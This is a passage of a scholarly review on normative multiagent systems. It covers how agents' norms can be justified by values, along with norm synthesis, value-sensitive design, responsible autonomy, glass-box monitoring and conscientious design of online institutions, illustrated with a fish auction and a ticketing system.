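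Designers can reply that ratings can cover more than selfish concerns. FIRE already keeps separate scores for price, quality and delivery, and a market could add one for fairness. Raters would then need to agree on what fairness means, and buyers would need a reason to give it weight when an unfair seller is cheaper. Reputation also leaves the choice of values open in the simulated world of Castelfranchi and colleagues. Gossip there protects the rule that food belongs to whoever was nearest when it appeared, but the same mechanism would protect a rule that gave all the food to the agents in one corner. The study's measurements of strength and attacks give a reason to prefer one rule to another, but only to someone who already values prosperity and peace.

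## Why a norm might need a value to justify it

Platforms, sanctions and gossip can enforce a bad rule as effectively as a good one. Some researchers concluded that a norm needs a justification from outside the rules themselves, and that values should provide it. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) argues that agents should be able to reason about the values a norm serves, so that they can break the norm when following it would defeat those values.

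### A reserve price in a glut

Suppose the auction house at Blanes, which has never had a reserve price, introduces one that forbids sales below 12 euros a box, to protect fishermen's income. The figures are invented. One evening every boat comes in full of sardines. A fisherman lands 40 boxes, and buyers in the hall take 15 at 12 euros each, which earns him 180 euros. The other 25 will rot by morning. A fishmeal plant offers 4 euros a box for them, or 100 euros in all.

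A selling program given only the rule can obey it or break it. If it ranks obligations first, it refuses to sell to the plant and the fish rots. If it ranks its owner's profit first, it sells whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine, whether or not there is a glut. An auction designer who knows only the rule can check that it is consistent with the other rules, count violations and raise the fine. But she cannot tell from this whether a sale to the plant is an offence or a case that the rule should have excepted.

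A program that is also given the rule's purpose can calculate that refusing to sell to the plant costs the fisherman 100 euros of the income the rule is meant to protect. It can also detect the risk that buyers in the hall will all wait for the leftovers if they learn that leftover boxes sell for 4 euros. The 40 boxes would then bring in 160 euros, less than the 180 he earns by obeying the rule. Selling to the plant avoids this, because the plant doesn't supply the hall's buyers with cheap fresh fish. The designer can use the same reasoning to write an exception for fish that leaves the fresh market.

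### When to break a rule, and how

Bench-Capon and Modgil rely most on the argument from unforeseen cases. They adapt an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a town puts up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park so that people there are safe. Then someone has a heart attack in the park, and the bollards stop the ambulance. A fine instead of bollards would also deter the ambulance driver. The designer may have proved that no vehicle can get in, but the proof covers only the situations in her model.

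Bench-Capon and Modgil take from the philosopher R. M. Hare the idea that a norm stores the conclusion of earlier moral thinking, so that people don't have to repeat it in every similar case. When a case is different, somebody has to think it through again. They want agents to be able to do this, using a method from earlier work on value-based argumentation. The designer maps the possible situations and how the agents' combined actions lead from one to another. She labels each change of situation by whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. The labels supply arguments for and against an action, and the agent's ranking of the values determines which arguments win.

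The worked example is the British law that drivers keep to the left, which serves both progress and safety. A stationary obstacle blocks one driver's lane while another car approaches, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver has five options (continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement), which gives 25 combinations. The table groups the main combinations.

| Driver's action | Oncoming driver's action | What suffers |
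|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | The driver's progress and safety, since he hits the obstacle |
| Stop | Continue | The driver's progress |
| Change lane | Continue or slow down | Both drivers' progress and safety, in a head-on collision |
| Change lane | Stop | The oncoming driver's progress |
| Mount the pavement | Any | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

If the driver stops, he obeys the law but makes no progress. If he changes lane, he gets through if the other driver stops, but otherwise they crash. A driver who ranks safety above progress therefore stops and waits. Once the oncoming car has passed, changing lane endangers nobody, so the same ranking now favours breaking the law. It also favours changing lane over mounting the pavement, which could still injure a pedestrian.

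The example is not really an unforeseen case, since drivers meet parked vans on most journeys and a traffic code can simply permit them to pass when the road is clear. Bench-Capon and Modgil also had to put the pedestrians into the model for the method to consider them. A program whose model left them out would rate driving on the pavement as highly as using the empty lane. Agents that reason about values therefore still depend on a designer to anticipate what can happen on the road, although she need not write a rule for every combination of events. Bench-Capon and Modgil list how to apply a ranking of values to a truly new situation as future work.

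### Conflict, choice, revision and explanation

Norms can also conflict. Suppose an older regional law obliges fishermen to sell all the edible fish they land. In the glut nobody will pay 12 euros for the last 25 boxes, so the fisherman must break either this law or the reserve price. Lawyers settle such conflicts by preferring the more specific rule to the general one, the later rule to the earlier one, and the rule from the higher authority to the rule from the lower. A program can apply these principles without knowing any values. Here the reserve price is the later rule, but the regional law comes from the higher authority, so two of the principles disagree. A further rule could put the higher authority first, but it would give the same answer whether one box or a whole catch was at stake. Bench-Capon and Modgil draw on Berman and Hafner's 1993 proposal that when precedents conflict,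 a judge should follow the one that serves the preferred purpose. This is a reasonable way to settle conflicts that the formal principles leave open or settle badly, but it doesn't make those principles redundant.

A third argument is that values can help a designer choose between rules that work equally well. The house could protect income with a reserve price, a limit on how many boxes each boat lands, or a levy in good weeks that pays fishermen in bad ones. If all three produce the same average income, a designer who considers only income has no reason to prefer one. But they differ in how much fish rots and which boats bear the losses, so she can choose by how much she values avoiding waste and treating the boats fairly.

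*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that makes this kind of choice. A decision-maker supplies candidate norms, and the program selects the compatible set that best fits the society's values. Norms are linked to values through actions. An obligation promotes a value if, by the standard of that value, performing the action is good and skipping it is bad. In the paper's example, agents walking between two points come across litter. One candidate norm permits agents to kick litter out of their way, another obliges them to clean up litter that blocks them, and a third obliges them to clean up all the litter they see. Every pair is incompatible or redundant, so the society can adopt only one. All three give agents clear instructions, and the choice between them depends on how much the society cares about clean streets.

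Rules may also need revision when circumstances change. If a public scheme began to guarantee fishermen a minimum income, the reserve price might do nothing except waste fish. A designer who didn't know why the house had introduced the reserve price would have no reason to reconsider it.

Bench-Capon and Modgil use one of Aesop's fables to show how a change in values can guide a change in norms. In the fable, an ant stores food all summer while a grasshopper plays and then starves. They imagine a society that forbids play and also forbids giving food to those who have played, because a ban that nobody enforces will collapse. If its members come to rank mercy above justice, they can allow a gift of food once. If they come to value culture, they can permit the kinds of play that others will pay for, such as singing. This is a thought experiment, so it gives no evidence of how real societies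 revised their norms.

The last argument is that people who live under a norm deserve an explanation. Bench-Capon and Modgil want designers to be able to persuade them instead of just imposing rules. Stating a rule's purpose also makes the rule easier to criticise. If the house tells the fisherman that the reserve price protects his income, he can point at the rotting sardines and reply that tonight it does the opposite. He would have nothing to dispute if the house told him only that the minimum is 12 euros. Explaining that the price protects fishermen's income may still not persuade a buyer. The method allows for this, since an argument succeeds only with people who rank its value highly enough.

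### Efficiency as a justification

A norm that keeps agents out of each other's way may not seem to need a value. For example, driving on the left is no fairer or kinder than driving on the right, but everyone benefits if all drivers do the same. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues built a program called IRON on this basis in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*. IRON proposes a norm after a conflict, like the legislator that Morales and two colleagues had designed earlier. A conflict here is any state that the designer has marked as undesired, such as a collision between computer-controlled cars at a junction. IRON picks one of the cars involved and forbids what that car did in the situation it faced.

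IRON then evaluates each norm by what happens when agents follow or break it. In the simplest version, which counts every outcome equally, the scores for a given moment are

effectiveness = times agents complied without a conflict / all times they complied

necessity = times agents violated the norm and a conflict followed / all violations

Suppose cars give way to the right 50 times, with 2 collisions, and fail to do so 20 times, with 15 collisions. The norm scores 0.96 for effectiveness and 0.75 for necessity. IRON combines each new score with the norm's record:

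new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest score

If effectiveness is 0.5 and α is 0.1, effectiveness rises only to 0.546, so a single good or bad moment has little influence. IRON removes or narrows a norm if either measure stays too low. Among rule sets that pass, it prefers the most compact, so it can merge separate rules on giving way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines into one rule on emergency vehicles. In simulations that Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues reported in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, IRON found effective and necessary norms even at violation rates of up to 50%.

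Morales and colleagues also explain why they give agents rules and not just a list of states to avoid. With only a list, each agent would have to work out how to avoid those states, which can be hard, and agents might choose incompatible solutions. Two cars that know only that they must not collide may both wait or both go. They could communicate, but at a junction there may be no time. This is a strong argument against leaving fast decisions to agents that reason from purposes.

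Morales and Wooldridge (2017) used an evolutionary method to find norms that are rational for each agent to follow, and tested it in simulated traffic. If complying serves every agent's interest, no agent needs a moral reason to comply. Bench-Capon and Modgil doubt that self-interest explains human norms. They cite reviews of 131 dictator games and 37 papers on ultimatum games, two kinds of experiment in which people divide money, and report that people did not behave as standard game theory predicts in any of them. This counts against self-interest as a theory of human behaviour, but much less against its use for software that maximises its own payoff.

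A more serious difficulty is that IRON cannot determine which states are undesired. Morales and colleagues leave that to its users. Suppose sellers keep to the reserve price for 100 boxes, of which 30 rot, and sell another 20 boxes below it. If the undesired state is a sale below 12 euros, the rule gets a perfect score on both measures, because compliance never leads to such a sale and violation always does. If the undesired state is a rotten box, effectiveness falls to 0.7 and necessity to 0, and IRON would eventually remove the rule.

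Efficiency can justify a norm only after someone has decided what to avoid, and that decision depends on values. The role of values is easy to overlook at a traffic junction, because nobody there wants a collision. Even so, the software may not need to represent values. A list of states to avoid is enough if people agree on it and it leaves out nothing important.

### Authority and agreement

The house could also tell the fisherman that the rule binds him because the proper authority issued it. This justification has an advantage where people disagree about values. Bench-Capon argues in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* that designers of open systems cannot simply impose norms, because they cannot assume that all agents follow the same ethical code. But the lack of a shared code is also a reason to have an authority, since traders who will never agree on whether income matters more than waste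 may still agree on who should decide.

Bench-Capon and Modgil themselves rely on authority. They suggest that designers look for an acceptable ranking of values in court decisions, and say that a single decision can set an important precedent if the appropriate authority made it at the appropriate level. Still, authority explains only why the fisherman should obey. The governing body's members need another reason to vote for a reserve price, since they can't cite a decision they haven't made yet.

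Agreement gives both the fisherman and the governing body a reason for the norm. Fishermen and buyers can all accept the reserve price without sharing a value. For example, the fishermen may want a steady income and the buyers a steady supply. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) adds participation to norm synthesis by letting agents influence which norms the system creates while it is running.

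However, an agreement may not cover what later happens. Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine that the ant has promised the grasshopper food in return for her singing, and then the harvest fails. The ant will starve if he gives her the food, and she will starve if he doesn't. They think he could justify either choice and quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that someone in urgent need may lawfully take another's property. They also say that both parties should have foreseen a bad harvest.

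A defender of agreement can reply that the parties should also agree on who decides the cases they did not plan for. This could work at Blanes if somebody can rule on the glut before the fish spoils, but that person will need a reason for the ruling. Agreement also leaves out people who took no part in it, such as neighbours who have to smell the rotting sardines.

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, explored John Rawls's theory of justice, which bases principles on what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Such an agreement can protect the neighbours, since anyone might turn out to be one of them. But Rawls ignores people's actual positions to make the agreement fair, so this version of agreement already relies on a value.

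### Objections to grounding norms in values

One objection is that values are too general to select a norm. *Rules are Made to be Broken*, by Bench-Capon and Modgil, gives the example of an ant who refuses to feed a grasshopper. He may be promoting justice, because she knew that winter was coming and chose not to work. But if he enjoyed her singing all summer, the food is payment for it, and justice requires him to feed her. Two ants who rank justice first can therefore disagree about whether to feed her.

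The objection shows that designers cannot derive norms from values alone, but they can still use values to test proposed norms. The aim of protecting fishermen's income doesn't determine whether the house should have a reserve price, a landing limit or a levy, but it does count against a rule that leads to all 40 boxes selling for 4 euros. Serramia and colleagues' method has the same division of labour, with people proposing the norms and the program only selecting among them.

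Another objection is that values conflict just as norms do, so appealing to values only replaces one kind of conflict with another. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the usual answer, that a value system helps an agent choose when goals conflict. Appealing to values also leaves fewer possible conflicts to resolve, since a rulebook with 50 norms has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, while five values have only ten pairs to rank.

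However, a simple ranking of values ignores how much an action promotes each one. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave that for later work and compare only the most important value at stake on each side. If income outranks avoiding waste, one extra euro justifies letting any amount of fish rot. Weighted values avoid this, but someone has to supply the weights. Bench-Capon and Modgil also accept that several rankings may be morally acceptable and think some diversity among agents may be useful. Two well-meaning sellers could then decide differently about the same glut, so the house would still need a common rule wherever their decisions have to match.

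In a market, the most important objection is that agents can use values as excuses. A fisherman who wants to undercut his neighbours can claim on any slow evening that there is a glut. One reply is that good reasoning about values excludes selfish violations. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, distinguish what an agent ought to do out of prudence from what it morally ought to do, and hold that a moral agent does not put its own lesser values above more important values of others. A fisherman who ruins the evening's prices for a small gain fails this test, but the test, like a social law, restrains only agents that apply it.

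Bench-Capon and Modgil also expect sanctions to remain. An agent with a good reason can break the norm and accept the penalty, or hope that the authority will waive it. They acknowledge that unless someone enforces the sanctions, agents may also break norms without an acceptable reason.

A better reply is that a stated purpose helps the house check excuses. It can use the hall's records and the plant's receipts to find out whether the boxes would otherwise have gone unsold and whether they left the fresh market. This would expose a seller who undercut his neighbours on an ordinary evening. The house could require sellers to ask for the exception, much as buyers at Blanes can ask the staff for more credit. The staff, rather than the seller, would then judge the excuse.

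The arguments from choice and revision withstand these objections best, because they require only that designers know what a rule is for. The argument from conflict also holds in cases where the formal principles fail, and explaining a rule is worthwhile even if the explanation doesn't persuade everyone. The argument from unforeseen cases is sound when applied to people with the authority to grant exceptions, but it is a much weaker reason to let every agent in an open market decide for itself, because a designer can't verify the agent's model of the situation or its motives.

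The reserve-price example included the rule's purpose from the start. A real auction house would first have to find out what fishermen, buyers and neighbours value, and then turn their answers into rules that software can apply.

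## Value-sensitive design and responsible autonomy in agent research

Designers outside agent research had already developed methods for finding out what people value and building those values into products. According to *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024), Batya Friedman and her colleagues have worked on one such method, value-sensitive design, since the 1980s. They came from the study of how people use computers, and Brey (2009) classes their approach as part of computer science, not of ethics. The approach is based on the premise that technology is never neutral, because every design makes some actions easy and others hard, and so favours some values over others.

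One route from there into agent research ran through Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The ethicists Jeroen van den Hoven and Ibo van de Poel and the software-agent researchers Catholijn Jonker and Virginia Dignum all worked there on "design for values", a wider family of methods that includes Friedman's. Jonker co-authored a report with Friedman and van den Hoven on a 2016 workshop where 41 researchers set an agenda for the approach. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) called value-sensitive design an ideal candidate for designing AI.

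### Investigating what people value

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Designers go back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Conceptual work establishes whom the design affects, what the relevant values mean and how to trade them off. Empirical work uses surveys, interviews and experiments to find out how people understand and rank those values, and whether a design succeeds. Technical work examines which values an existing technology supports or hinders, or creates a new technology to support the values already identified.

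An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers first identified five criteria for informed consent online: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then applied them to successive versions of two web browsers. By 1999 the browsers gave users more information and more options than in 1995, but they still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings. The team modified a third browser to list each new cookie in a sidebar, where users could click to manage it. Evaluations led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start to answer them by rote.

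Friedman and colleagues also distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In another project, a large office screen showed a live view of a public plaza as a substitute for a window. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, filmed without their knowledge, were indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30. Men on the plaza were more often concerned about the display of people's images than men who had watched the screen, so a study of the office workers alone would have understated the objections. For a new auction system at Blanes, the indirect stakeholders would include neighbours who smell the unsold fish.

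Some projects involve too many values for designers to build in all of them. UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how a city will develop under different policies, had to serve people who wanted walkable streets, affordable housing or room for business. Its designers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy. They treated the rest as stakeholder values, which the program should help people assess without favouring any. This decision affected the code, because a program that could not represent walking would have been unfair to people who cared about it, and modelling journeys on foot requires a finer map than modelling car traffic.

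### From a value to a testable requirement

These investigations produce a list of values and some idea of what they mean, but that is still too vague to build from. In 2013 van de Poel proposed translating values into design requirements through a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts his example of housing for hens. One norm that serves the value of animal welfare is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements make this measurable by specifying at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

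A designer can work down the hierarchy by asking what a value requires in a particular setting, or up it by asking what a requirement is for. In van de Poel's terms, the floor area requirement exists "for the sake of" living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. Before working down, someone has to choose a conception of the value, as van de Poel illustrates with a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app may collect more, but needs a screen where users decide who receives their data and a database that records their decisions.

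The same steps can fill a gap in the electronic fish auction, where a remote buyer could lose boxes of fish because their messages arrived half a second late, even though every message followed the script. The figures in this example are invented.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Conception | Buyers have an equal chance to bid wherever they are |
| Norm | The house must give all buyers the same time to respond to each price |
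| Display requirement | Each price appears on all screens within 0.05 seconds |
| Bidding requirement | The buyer who pressed first wins, even if another bid arrives first |

A program can test both requirements against the auction's log. If a price appears on a remote screen half a second after it appears in the hall, the auction fails the display requirement. The house could meet it by delaying the hall display by half a second. A programmer later puzzled by the delay could follow the links upwards to find its purpose, which was not possible with an ISLANDER file.

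The hierarchy suited researchers who already had formal norms. They had languages for writing norms, the middle level, and software for detecting violations. They could also connect the levels with the "counts as" relation from deontic logic, since meeting the two requirements counts as giving buyers equal time in this auction. They had much less to offer on values, the top level. In *Responsible Technologies*, Osman and Sierra (2018) noted extensive work on specifying norms in logic, but "almost nothing on values".

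### Agreements within norms

Agent researchers had also come to need values in their own work. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings introduced the term "agreement technologies" in the early 2000s for a combination of techniques from multiagent systems. Carles Sierra, one of the builders of electronic institutions, developed the idea in a Spanish research project. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the layers of the resulting architecture. Shared vocabularies let agents understand each other. Norms determine which agreements are valid, and organisations narrow the choice further. Agents then settle on one by arguing and negotiating, and trust and reputation mechanisms track whether they keep it.

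Suppose the norms at Blanes allow any supply contract at 5 euros a box or more, and two programs agree on 5.50. Their agreement is valid even if the price doesn't cover the fisherman's fuel. He may then have a poor deal, but the architecture has no layer for judging this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that agreement technologies also need a way to ensure that agreements respect ethical principles and values.

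Osman and Sierra wanted the users of a technology to decide its values. Users would discuss their needs, values and norms in ordinary language, and software would translate the result into logic, check it for contradictions and update the program. These discussions and automatic updates were still only planned, but Osman and Sierra illustrated them with uHelp, an app that finds trustworthy volunteers for everyday tasks, which they had tested with single parents in Barcelona. In an imagined discussion, a mother proposes adding identity card numbers to user profiles because her child's school asks for them. The app shows that 55% of members rank security above privacy. The members agree to make the number optional, and the app will not ask anyone who leaves it out to collect children from school.

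### Responsible autonomy

In 2014 Huib Aldewereld, Virginia Dignum and Yao-hua Tan published a chapter on design for values in software development. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, draw three activities from it. Developers identify the values of the society concerned, decide how the system will handle moral questions, and link the values to formal requirements and functions. A reviewer can then check for requirements with no linked value and values with no linked requirement, since either shows that part of the work is missing.

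In her paper on responsible autonomy, Dignum argued that AI systems should consider the moral consequences of their decisions, and proposed three principles. Accountability means that people can derive an account of a decision from the algorithms and data behind it, including the values and norms the system used. Responsibility requires a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed to it. Transparency means that people can inspect how the algorithms work and where the data came from.

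Dignum also describes four ways to place a moral decision, which the table applies to Blanes.

| What decides | Example at Blanes | Who is accountable, according to Dignum |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A member of staff extends a buyer's credit | The user |
| Regulation built into the environment | The platform blocks a bid above the buyer's credit | The institution |
| An artificial moral agent, which reasons about values | A selling program weighs income against waste | The system, by explaining itself |
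| Chance | The auctioneer tosses a coin between tied buyers | Nobody |

Regulation here means regimentation, so electronic institutions already provided one of the four. The entry for chance seems wrong for Blanes, because the house chose to settle ties with a coin and can be asked to defend that rule. The entry for artificial moral agents is more troublesome, because a selling program may explain why it let the fish rot but cannot compensate the fisherman. Dignum herself writes in the same paper that AI systems are fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users.

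Later work assigned responsibility to people. Aler Tubella and colleagues, including Dignum, define responsible AI as human responsibility for developing intelligent systems. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise interprets Dignum's principle of responsibility as applying to the developers and organisations that use AI. An auditor can check responsibility in this sense by asking who supplied the selling program, who set its weights and who approved its use. The 2018 Dagstuhl seminar addressed the harder question of how to divide responsibility among several agents.

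*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) argues that research on responsible AI concentrates on design methods and checklists for developers, and should pay more attention to how an agent uses its autonomy once it is running. It proposes consent as a crucial part of any justification for the agent's decisions. The criticism is only partly fair to Dignum, whose artificial moral agents deliberate while they run. However, her principles do not include consent, so a fisherman could receive a full explanation of a sale he never agreed to let a program make.

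### The glass box

An explanation may be impossible to obtain if the system is a neural network or a company keeps its workings secret. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore proposed checking only a system's inputs and outputs. In the interpretation stage, people translate values into norms, and norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, a monitor checks the system against those requirements, which form a "glass box" around it.

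Their example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. They suggest several norms for fairness and one for privacy, including these:

- The bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income.
- Customers in the same five-year age bracket, whose monthly incomes differ by no more than 100 dollars and whose loans differ by no more than 5,000 dollars, should get the same decision.
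- Customers must give the bank the personal information that the tax agency has, and nothing more.

Suppose a customer expects to earn 3,000 dollars a month and the payments would be 840 dollars, or 28%. If the network refuses her, the monitor records a violation and needs no information about the reason. If the payments would be 1,050 dollars, or 35%, the network may accept or refuse. If the bank's form includes a question about whether she plans to work part-time after having a child, the monitor flags the input, even though the answer might improve the prediction. The same monitor can compare two banks with quite different software, or test one bank against two interpretations of fairness.

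Good limits are hard to choose. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that an interest cap of 1.5 times the central bank's rate becomes very difficult to maintain when that rate falls to zero. Comparing each decision with all earlier ones is also slow, since 10,000 applications make about 50 million pairs.

The norm on similar customers also has a logical flaw. Take three people in the same age bracket who want the same loan and earn 3,000, 3,090 and 3,180 dollars. The first two must get the same decision, and so must the last two, so all three must be treated alike even though the lowest and highest incomes differ by more than 100 dollars. With enough applicants in between, the bank could not refuse anyone in the age bracket for having too low an income without breaking the norm. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer their norms only as illustrations, and writing this one out makes the flaw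 easy to find. They left a formal language for the requirements and a working implementation to future research.

### Checking the step from value to norm

A monitor can check whether a system meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements capture the value. Aler Tubella and colleagues write that a system which stays inside the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value, but this guarantee holds only for the interpretation of the value that somebody chose. In the fish auction, all screens could change together and the log could record every press correctly, yet a program that reacts in a hundredth of a second could still beat every human buyer.

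The hen example shows the same gap. 450 square centimetres is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, so a cage that passes the inspection may still be a bad place for a hen. At van de Poel's lecture in Delft, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. He agreed that the question matters morally, but said that his approach does not cover it. His test for a norm is whether it is an appropriate and sufficient response to the value, and people have to judge that for themselves. In 2024 he conceded that there were no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the intended values.

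The best reply is that a written hierarchy makes the judgement easier to dispute. Van de Poel suggested using the hierarchy to map disagreements as well as to design. Two buyers who argue about the auction may find that they both value fairness, but that one takes it to mean equal time and the other equal chances of winning. The auction house then knows what to discuss. This falls short of verification, but without the hierarchy the buyers might argue about the half-second delay and never mention their different ideas of fairness.

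### Choosing the stakeholders and values

Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, acknowledge that value sensitive design had not directly addressed power. Researchers decide which stakeholders are heard, in what order and how. Van de Poel adds that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised groups or future generations.

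Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes the practical side of this problem, based on an attempt to apply the method to a set of values called Tada. Inviting representatives of every interest group takes a lot of work. A smaller group can do the job if it properly records how it reached its decisions. This makes the group answerable for its choices, but it does not give a voice to those left out, such as the neighbours when a committee includes only fishermen and auctioneers.

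Asking more people does not settle which values a design should follow, because a majority may want something unjust. Dignum warns that what is socially accepted is not always morally acceptable. Van de Poel wants stakeholders' values to be examined critically, possibly through collective deliberation, and not left to designers or their clients alone. He also notes that people can agree on requirements while disagreeing about values, as fishermen and buyers might when they agree on a reserve price. Of these points, the last is probably the most useful for an open market.

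The same questions recur in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which proposes a different framework, also named Glassbox, that puts normative choices into an explicit network of probabilities. The paper asks who specifies the network, under what authority, and how experts resolve their disagreements. A mistake at this level spreads unnoticed through the rest of the system, and orderly records may give the results more authority than they deserve. The paper answers that people can examine, challenge and correct an explicit structure in ways that they cannot with an opaque model. This helps the neighbours only if they have somewhere to take a complaint. *Designing for Accountable Agents* cites Michael Winikoff's proposal that trust in autonomous systems requires such a framework for recourse, along with explanation and verification.

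Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn value systems from people's behaviour, which could reduce the dependence on designers. However, their method starts from a list of values already identified for the domain, so people still choose the values. They tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and the other about choosing routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

### Evidence from use

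Few projects show whether value-sensitive design improves the systems people use. Van de Poel found that there seem to be few good examples of projects in which designers handled several values from start to finish and someone then evaluated the result systematically. The early projects mostly demonstrated that the work was possible. The cookie project showed that designers could turn a definition of informed consent into browser software, but not that users then made better-informed choices. UrbanSim's developers compared its forecast of where jobs would be in an Oregon urban area in 1994 with where they were, and found a correlation of 0.917. That is good evidence for the forecast, but it doesn't show that planning became fairer or more democratic.

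The 2016 workshop proposed collecting failed projects as well as successful ones, and testing whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of ordinary design. For the fish auction, such a test could compare versions with and without the two fairness requirements, and measure how often remote buyers lose boxes they bid for first. An auction house might not want to run this test on live sales, because it could affect customers' income. Van de Poel recommends using prototypes to see whether a design realises its intended value. For a set of norms, the easiest prototype to build is a simulation in which agents follow or break them.

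## Institutions designed and tested against stated values

The builders of electronic institutions were well placed to run such tests because their platforms already recorded everything participants did, but they had no explicit statement of what the rules were for. Some of them later took up what the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the value alignment problem. He had asked AI researchers to build systems that are provably aligned with human values.

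Pablo Noriega, Harko Verhagen, Julian Padget and Mark d'Inverno developed conscientious design, a method for building stated values into an online system and then checking whether the system serves them. They outlined it as a research programme in a 2016 manifesto on what they then called hybrid online social systems. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues continued the work in three later papers. *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (2021) used the name "online institutions" and matched the method to ethics guidelines from the European Union and the engineers' association IEEE. *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions* (2022) presented the method as a response to Russell and gave eleven rules of thumb for applying it. *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (2023) set out the assumptions behind it.

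In their 2023 paper, Noriega and colleagues narrow Russell's problem to online institutions, such as Uber and Amazon. These are the broader form of electronic institution, in which people and programs interact within a legal and social setting. They divide the problem into embedding values, which means choosing rules and features that lead participants towards valued outcomes, and assessing alignment, which means finding out how far those outcomes occur. They read "provably aligned" less strictly than Russell's wording suggests, as requiring an informal but objective check and not necessarily a mathematical proof.

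Conscientious design borrows stakeholder participation from value-sensitive design and adds three categories of value. Thoroughness covers the system's technical quality, mindfulness covers its effects on people's needs and well-being, and responsibility covers its wider effects and liabilities. Designers use the categories as a checklist so that a team focused on reliability, for example, doesn't forget privacy.

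### World, institution and technology

The method describes every online institution by three components, called the WIT model. The world (W) is the part of reality that matters to the activity, the institution (I) is an abstract model of that part together with the rules, and the technology (T) is the software that runs it. For Uber, the world includes passengers on the pavement and cars in traffic. The institution includes a rule that assigns a passenger the closest available car but gives priority to cars with higher customer ratings. Noriega and colleagues use this rule as an example of fairness. The technology includes the app.

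Each pair of components is linked in both directions, and designers check each of the six links separately. The institution has to represent the right features of the world, and its decisions must take effect there. Programmers work from the institution's specification and have to implement it correctly. The interface carries people's actions into the software and the results back to them. If Uber sends a passenger a distant car, the fault may lie in the rule for assigning cars, in the code or in a wrong location from her phone, and each fault needs a different repair.

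An institution is cohesive if an action that counts in one component has a counterpart in the other two. It has integrity if only admitted agents can act, the interfaces work, and nobody can corrupt the data. It must also be compatible with the law, technical standards and business practices around it. The WIT model covers much more of what a working market needs than an ISLANDER file, which described only the rules.

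The "objective stance" connects values to this model. It is the assumption that designers can measure alignment as a function of the state of the world, defined as a finite set of observable facts that the institution recognises. The argument is that a value ranks states, and if a state consists only of observable facts, the ranking must depend on those facts. Designers can therefore turn the preferred states into goals and measure how far the institution has reached them.

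### One value in a ticketing system

The 2022 paper illustrates the method with Easyrider, an imaginary online institution through which a railway company sells tickets. Travel agencies, which are software agents, buy tickets from the company and resell them to passengers. One of the passengers' values is flexibility.

| Step | Flexibility in Easyrider |
|---|---|
| Goal | Passengers can buy tickets at the last minute |
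| Instruments | A norm that allows purchases and returns until five minutes before departure; ticket machines at stations |
| Observable measures | Tickets sold close to departure; tickets sold by machine |
| Threshold | Late purchases make up more than 10% of sales |

The norm regulates something passengers could already do online, while the machine adds a new action and needs rules of its own. Designers can also influence people with information. To support the company's environmental aims, for example, Easyrider shows passengers messages about the benefits of rail travel.

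Suppose that the railway sells 1,000 tickets a day, 60 of them late purchases. At 6%, flexibility is below its threshold. After the company extends the deadline and installs machines, late purchases rise to 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, which meets the goal. The 2023 paper calls such a threshold an aspiration level. Its evaluation also covers whether the instruments are adequate, given their cost and side effects, and whether each stakeholder finds them acceptable.

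The railway company, as owner, has other values to consider, including a return on its investment. In the example, this goal is met when 60% to 80% of the seats in a carriage are occupied. If late buyers push occupancy to 95%, the instruments miss this goal even though they meet another. The company also decides whether the machines are worth their cost.

The builder checks that the system is cohesive and has integrity. It also values serving the owner's and users' values, so it cannot count the work as successful until they agree that it has interpreted those values properly. The users disagree in this case because passengers gain flexibility, while travel agencies want profit and may lose sales to the machines. Each stakeholder uses a function to combine its scores into an overall assessment, and another function combines all the stakeholders' assessments. Noriega and colleagues leave the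 choice of these functions open.

### How alignment became a number

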